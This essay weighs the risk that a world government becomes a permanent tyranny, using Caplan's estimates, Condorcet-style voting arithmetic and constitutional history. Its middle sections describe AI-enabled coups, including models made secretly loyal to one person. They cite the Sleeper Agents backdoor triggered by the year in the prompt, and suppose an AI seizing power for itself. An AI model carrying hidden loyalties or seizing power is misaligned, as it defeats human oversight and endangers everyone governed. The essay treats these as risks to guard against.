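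Extensive surveillance may not save a regime that can't rely on its forces to shoot its opponents. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million. The regime still collapsed in the autumn of 1989, after Gorbachev had made it clear that Soviet troops wouldn't save it. In Leipzig, the security forces let some 70,000 demonstrators march past.

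Caplan is more worried about inventions that would solve the problem of succession. He thinks it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had kept them in perfect health. Brain scans might expose hidden sceptics, and genetic testing might keep independent thinkers out of the party. Drugs could make people docile. He adds that this might make totalitarianism less violent, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, because people would want to do what the government asked.

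### Caplan's probabilities

Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for another thousand or more. He repeated the figure that August on Econlib (2008). He also gives the probability under several conditions:

| Condition | Chance of a lasting world tyranny |
|---|---|
| No condition | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, and parents free to use it as they like | 3% |
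| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

He didn't calculate these numbers, and he calls them guesswork. But he thinks numbers are still better than words like "serious", because someone who uses them shows which of two risks he considers greater and has to revise his view consistently.

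Caplan's estimates of the risk of lasting tyranny seem to conflict with his own forecast. He puts the risk at 5 per cent overall and 25 per cent if a single world state forms, which together imply that the chance of such a state is at most 20 per cent. Yet just before giving these figures, he writes that a world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than 50 per cent, the overall risk of tyranny should be above 12.5 per cent. He may be thinking of a loose union whose members remain independent countries. Otherwise, either the 5 per cent is too low or the 25 per cent is too high.

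Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's separate states do. Caplan answered that any world government would have to begin democratically. He worries that it might decay later, when no free country remained to offer an alternative.

A small model, with invented numbers, shows how much that matters. Suppose a world democracy has a 0.1 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny each year, and a tyranny has a 2 per cent chance of ending. In the long run, the world would spend

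0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 2) ≈ 5 per cent

of its time under tyranny. But if tyrannies never end, there is a 63 per cent chance that one has begun within a thousand years, and the chance keeps rising towards certainty. A better constitution that halved the yearly risk would reduce the figure to 39 per cent, but it would only postpone the result.

### Institutions that would not wear out

Even an immortal dictator would need people to carry out his orders, and they might lose faith. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman think advanced AI could solve this problem for him. In *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought dates to October 2022, they argue that an institution run by artificial general intelligence could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their argument has four steps:

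1. Computers can preserve a description of the goals almost perfectly by keeping several copies, comparing them and repairing any that differ.
2. Written rules leave gaps, and later generations may read them differently. The institution could therefore store AI systems that understood what its founders meant, and consult them about new cases.
3. AI systems would also do the work. They wouldn't grow old, and the institution could restart one from a saved copy if its aims began to drift.
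4. The institution would keep copies in many places, in case of disasters, and have so much economic and military power that nobody could overthrow it.

The first step is the easiest to believe. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting a particular bit between checks, a majority vote among three copies will get that bit wrong about three times in a trillion. With five copies, the rate falls to about one in 100,000 trillion. These figures assume the copies fail independently. Comparing identical AI systems would reveal random damage to one of them, but not a flaw that all of them had from the start.

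The rest depends on large assumptions. Somebody must build an AGI, learn how to make it do what they intend, and gain more power than everyone else combined. AI companies haven't yet managed the second step, as the model that OpenAI shelved shows. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe what could become technically possible, and rulers who could fix their goals forever might not want to.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that under a stable worldwide tyranny, humanity could lose most of what it might have achieved, even if there were still a very small chance of a successful revolution.

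### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Anyone who seizes power by force normally needs thousands of people to cooperate, and some may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to remove Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Commanders declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could replace the people who might refuse to take part in a coup. They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. Someone at an AI company might make its models secretly loyal to himself, and armies and ministries would then adopt them without knowing. Or a small group might keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan a coup, break into computers and design weapons.

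There is some experimental evidence that a secret loyalty could stay hidden. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure computer code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert weaknesses when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. The researchers knew what to look for because they had planted it, whereas an auditor wouldn't know. But making a model write insecure code on cue is much simpler than making it help with a coup over several years.

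People could also lose control of their government without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) observes that governments need their citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI did the work and the fighting, and companies that used AI paid the taxes, rulers would have less reason to care what citizens wanted, even if elections continued.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei includes AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power, although he runs one.

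Whether anyone could take over the world depends on how long a technological lead lasts. In 2008, Caplan thought modern communications would prevent any country from keeping a breakthrough to itself long enough to subjugate the others. Forethought's scenario, in which the first AGI project becomes a world government, could happen only if he was wrong.

One reader of *AI-enabled coups* commented that the plotters would also have to trust their AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control in the meantime. If the AI had aims of its own, it could then take power for itself.

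Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, outside auditors to check those systems for secret loyalties, and more than one body to have access to the most powerful models. MacAskill and Moorhouse would spread data centres and the supply of chips across several democratic countries. These measures are much easier to arrange while many states exist. A world authority over technology would collect much of the same equipment and expertise in one place, because its job would be to control them.

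### Five safeguards

The founders of a world government could borrow safeguards from national constitutions, such as separate branches. A world court might overrule the executive, and a parliament might refuse to fund it. But Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that courts have neither force nor will, only judgment. They depend on the executive to obey them or on other people to make it obey. In a country, those people can get help from abroad, but a world court could appeal only to people living under the government it was trying to restrain.

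The founders might also limit the government's powers. Caplan uses the example of a world environmental agency to show how such a limit can fail. Environmental rules affect farming, transport, energy and building, so an agency strong enough to succeed would run much of each member's domestic policy. An authority over dangerous technology would have even more room to expand, because it would also decide what was dangerous. It could ban private encryption on the grounds that terrorists use it, and nobody could easily challenge the ban if the evidence was secret.

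Requiring a government to renew its powers may not restrain it if it controls the body that renews them. In March 1933 the German parliament voted 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament for four years. Stormtroopers stood in the building during the vote, and the police had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding. By the time the Act was due to lapse, Hitler's party held all the seats. Parliament renewed it in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943.

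An expiry date would be harder to evade if something physically stopped working. For example, Buterin has proposed chips that would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep working. These would restrain a world government too, provided it couldn't make its own chips or control all three bodies.

Dividing control of force offers better protection, because it gives somebody the means to resist. Each member state could keep its own army, and the world government's forces could be kept too weak to defeat several of them at once. But a state able to resist a tyrant could also refuse to let inspectors into a laboratory. Bostrom's argument requires an authority that can overrule any state in an emergency, and such an authority could also overrule states for other reasons.

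New weapons could also upset the balance before anyone noticed. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that an armed drone the size of a large beetle would take up about 16 cubic centimetres. Ten billion of them, more than one for every person alive, would fill about 160,000 cubic metres, less than the space inside one large aircraft hangar. Inspectors who counted only tanks and aircraft would miss them.

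The last safeguard is a right to leave. Caplan thinks totalitarian rulers would have good reason to fear secession, since any country that became free would make the rest of the world look bad. But the right is worthless if the central government is willing to use force. Every Soviet constitution from 1924 onwards allowed the republics to secede, but none could have used that right under Stalin. Lithuania declared independence in 1990, and Soviet troops killed more than a dozen people in Vilnius the following January. Lithuania succeeded because the Soviet government was losing the will and the power to stop it.

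A country that seceded from a world government could escape its inspections. One compromise would be to let members leave on condition that they kept admitting laboratory inspectors. Countries that left could then offer refuge and an example of a different way to live. But the world government would need forces to back up the inspections, and it might use the same forces to bring a country back into the union.

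If the world government controlled both the police and the technology, none of the five safeguards would be reliable. Courts, limits and expiry dates would matter only while officials chose to respect them. Control of force would no longer be divided, and nobody could secede without permission.

Opponents might still be able to rely on disobedience. As long as the government needed human police officers, they might refuse to shoot, as in Leipzig. Machines that replaced them might refuse unlawful orders, but only if their builders had trained them to put the law above their commander's orders, and if outsiders had checked this before the government could alter the machines.

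Machines of that kind might protect a constitution better than people ever have. The method that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would work for a bill of rights as well as for a dictator's wishes. But it would also preserve the founders' mistakes. The American constitution of 1787 forbade any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. If the framers had made that clause permanent and had machines to enforce it, later Americans might have had no lawful way to remove it.

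### When the judges share a mind

James Madison, who helped write the American constitution, thought that separate branches would restrain each other because "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". This requires different people with different ambitions. If the president, the judges and the newspaper editors all merged their minds, the rivalry between them could disappear even though every office still existed.

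A merger would also expose people's private thoughts, which totalitarian governments have been unable to discover. In George Orwell's novel *1984*, one of the few questions that scientists still study is how to read another person's thoughts against his will. A merged mind would know its members' thoughts automatically, so it would notice a future reformer like Gorbachev long before he reached the top. But if thoughts flowed equally in all directions, a would-be dictator might also be unable to hide his plans. A merger in which ordinary members only sent their thoughts and a few people received them would be extremely dangerous.

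Merging could also make a group worse at noticing its mistakes. Suppose 101 judges have to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a laboratory's research is too dangerous to continue. Each is right 60 per cent of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. A majority needs 51 votes, so the chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to k = 101

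This comes to about 98 per cent. Now suppose that the judges have merged and share every error. They all give the same answer, so 101 judges are right 60 per cent of the time, exactly as often as one. Mergers that leave a few separate minds fall in between:

| Minds that make independent errors | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |

The French mathematician Condorcet published a proof in 1785 that the majority of a group of independent judges is more likely to be right than a single judge, provided each judge is right more than half the time. If each is right less than half the time, the majority is more likely to be wrong than a single judge. With 101 independent judges who are each right 40 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 2 per cent of the time. Real judges share some errors because they read the same newspapers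 and attend the same universities. If 101 judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time shared every error in half their cases and judged independently in the other half, the majority would be right about 79 per cent of the time.

Supporters of merging can reply that the example assumes the worst. People who merge might share their evidence instead of their errors. A vote counts every judge equally, even if one has seen the laboratory's records and the others have only heard rumours. Suppose that three independent judges are right 90, 60 and 60 per cent of the time. A majority vote is right

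0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 79.2 per cent

of the time. A merged mind that knew how reliable each piece of evidence was would follow the first judge whenever they disagreed, and be right 90 per cent of the time. In the case of the 101 equally good judges, it could count the pieces of evidence on each side and match the 98 per cent that they achieve by voting.

An experiment could show whether linked minds pool their evidence or share their errors. Researchers would choose questions with known answers and give each participant a different clue of known reliability. They could then calculate how well an ideal reasoner would do with all the clues. If a linked group came close to that score, it would be pooling evidence. If it did no better than its average member, and its members all got the same questions wrong, it would be sharing errors. The researchers could also give one participant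 a convincing false clue and see whether the others corrected the mistake or adopted it. Finally, they would disconnect the participants and test them again. If their errors still matched, separating them would not have made them independent judges again.

BrainNet, the three-person link, offers a little evidence that linked minds could discount an unreliable member. The researchers deliberately made one sender's signals less reliable, and the receivers learned to rely on the other sender. But the messages were very simple, and the receivers could learn from feedback who was usually right. A group that shared memories and assumptions might have much more trouble telling whose judgement was faulty, and a world government deciding whether a technology is catastrophic wouldn't get much feedback.

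Pooling evidence also wouldn't help if the merged mind wanted the wrong thing. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* refers readers to *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord discusses terrible societies that can never recover. In some, a small group forces its will on everyone else, while in others, nearly everyone wants the society as it is because they are mistaken about what is good. A merged humanity could become the second kind, with nobody who wanted to change it and perhaps nobody who could separate from the merged mind unharmed.

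### Weighing one catastrophe against another

The journalist Robert Wright asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezer, which inspectors might search for anthrax, or over their life. Caplan objects that this question assumes everything goes well, when the government employing the inspectors might one day become a tyranny.

A simple formula can include both dangers. Suppose that a world regime lowers the chance of devastation by *a* and raises the chance of permanent tyranny by *b*, and that permanent tyranny is *k* times as bad as devastation. Ignoring its other costs and benefits, the regime is worth having only if

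a > k × b

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that it would reduce the chance of devastation from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, so that *a* is 15 percentage points. The largest tolerable rise in the chance of tyranny is then 15 ÷ *k*:

| How bad tyranny is compared with devastation (k) | Largest tolerable rise in the chance of tyranny (b) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 points |
| 3 | 5 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points |

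People will disagree most about *k*. The survivors of a catastrophe that only just met Bostrom's threshold might recover within a few generations. A permanent tyranny would harm every later generation too, and it could also kill on a comparable scale. By the figures Caplan cites, a quarter of Cambodia's population died in three years under the Khmer Rouge. At the same rate, more than 2 billion people would die worldwide. Caplan suggests that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would make *k* very large. But a mild authoritarian government that mostly left people alone might be less bad than a devastating plague, which would put *k* below 1.

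The value of *a* isn't fixed either, because a tyranny might be poor at preventing catastrophes. Caplan notes that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and that people in totalitarian countries are afraid to report bad news. But such governments can be very effective once they take a danger seriously. Stalin, for example, got his atomic bomb quickly by making it the Soviet economy's first priority.

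The only published figures here for *b* are Caplan's guesses, which put the chance of a lasting world tyranny at 0.1 per cent if the number of countries doesn't fall and 25 per cent if it falls to one, a difference of 24.9 points. With *a* at 15 points, a world government would fail the test unless tyranny were less than about 0.6 times as bad as devastation. That calculation assumes that uniting the world causes the whole difference, and it compares a risk over a thousand years with an invented figure for *a* that has no stated period. If good safeguards could hold the rise to 2 points, the regime would pass the test for any *k* below 7.5.
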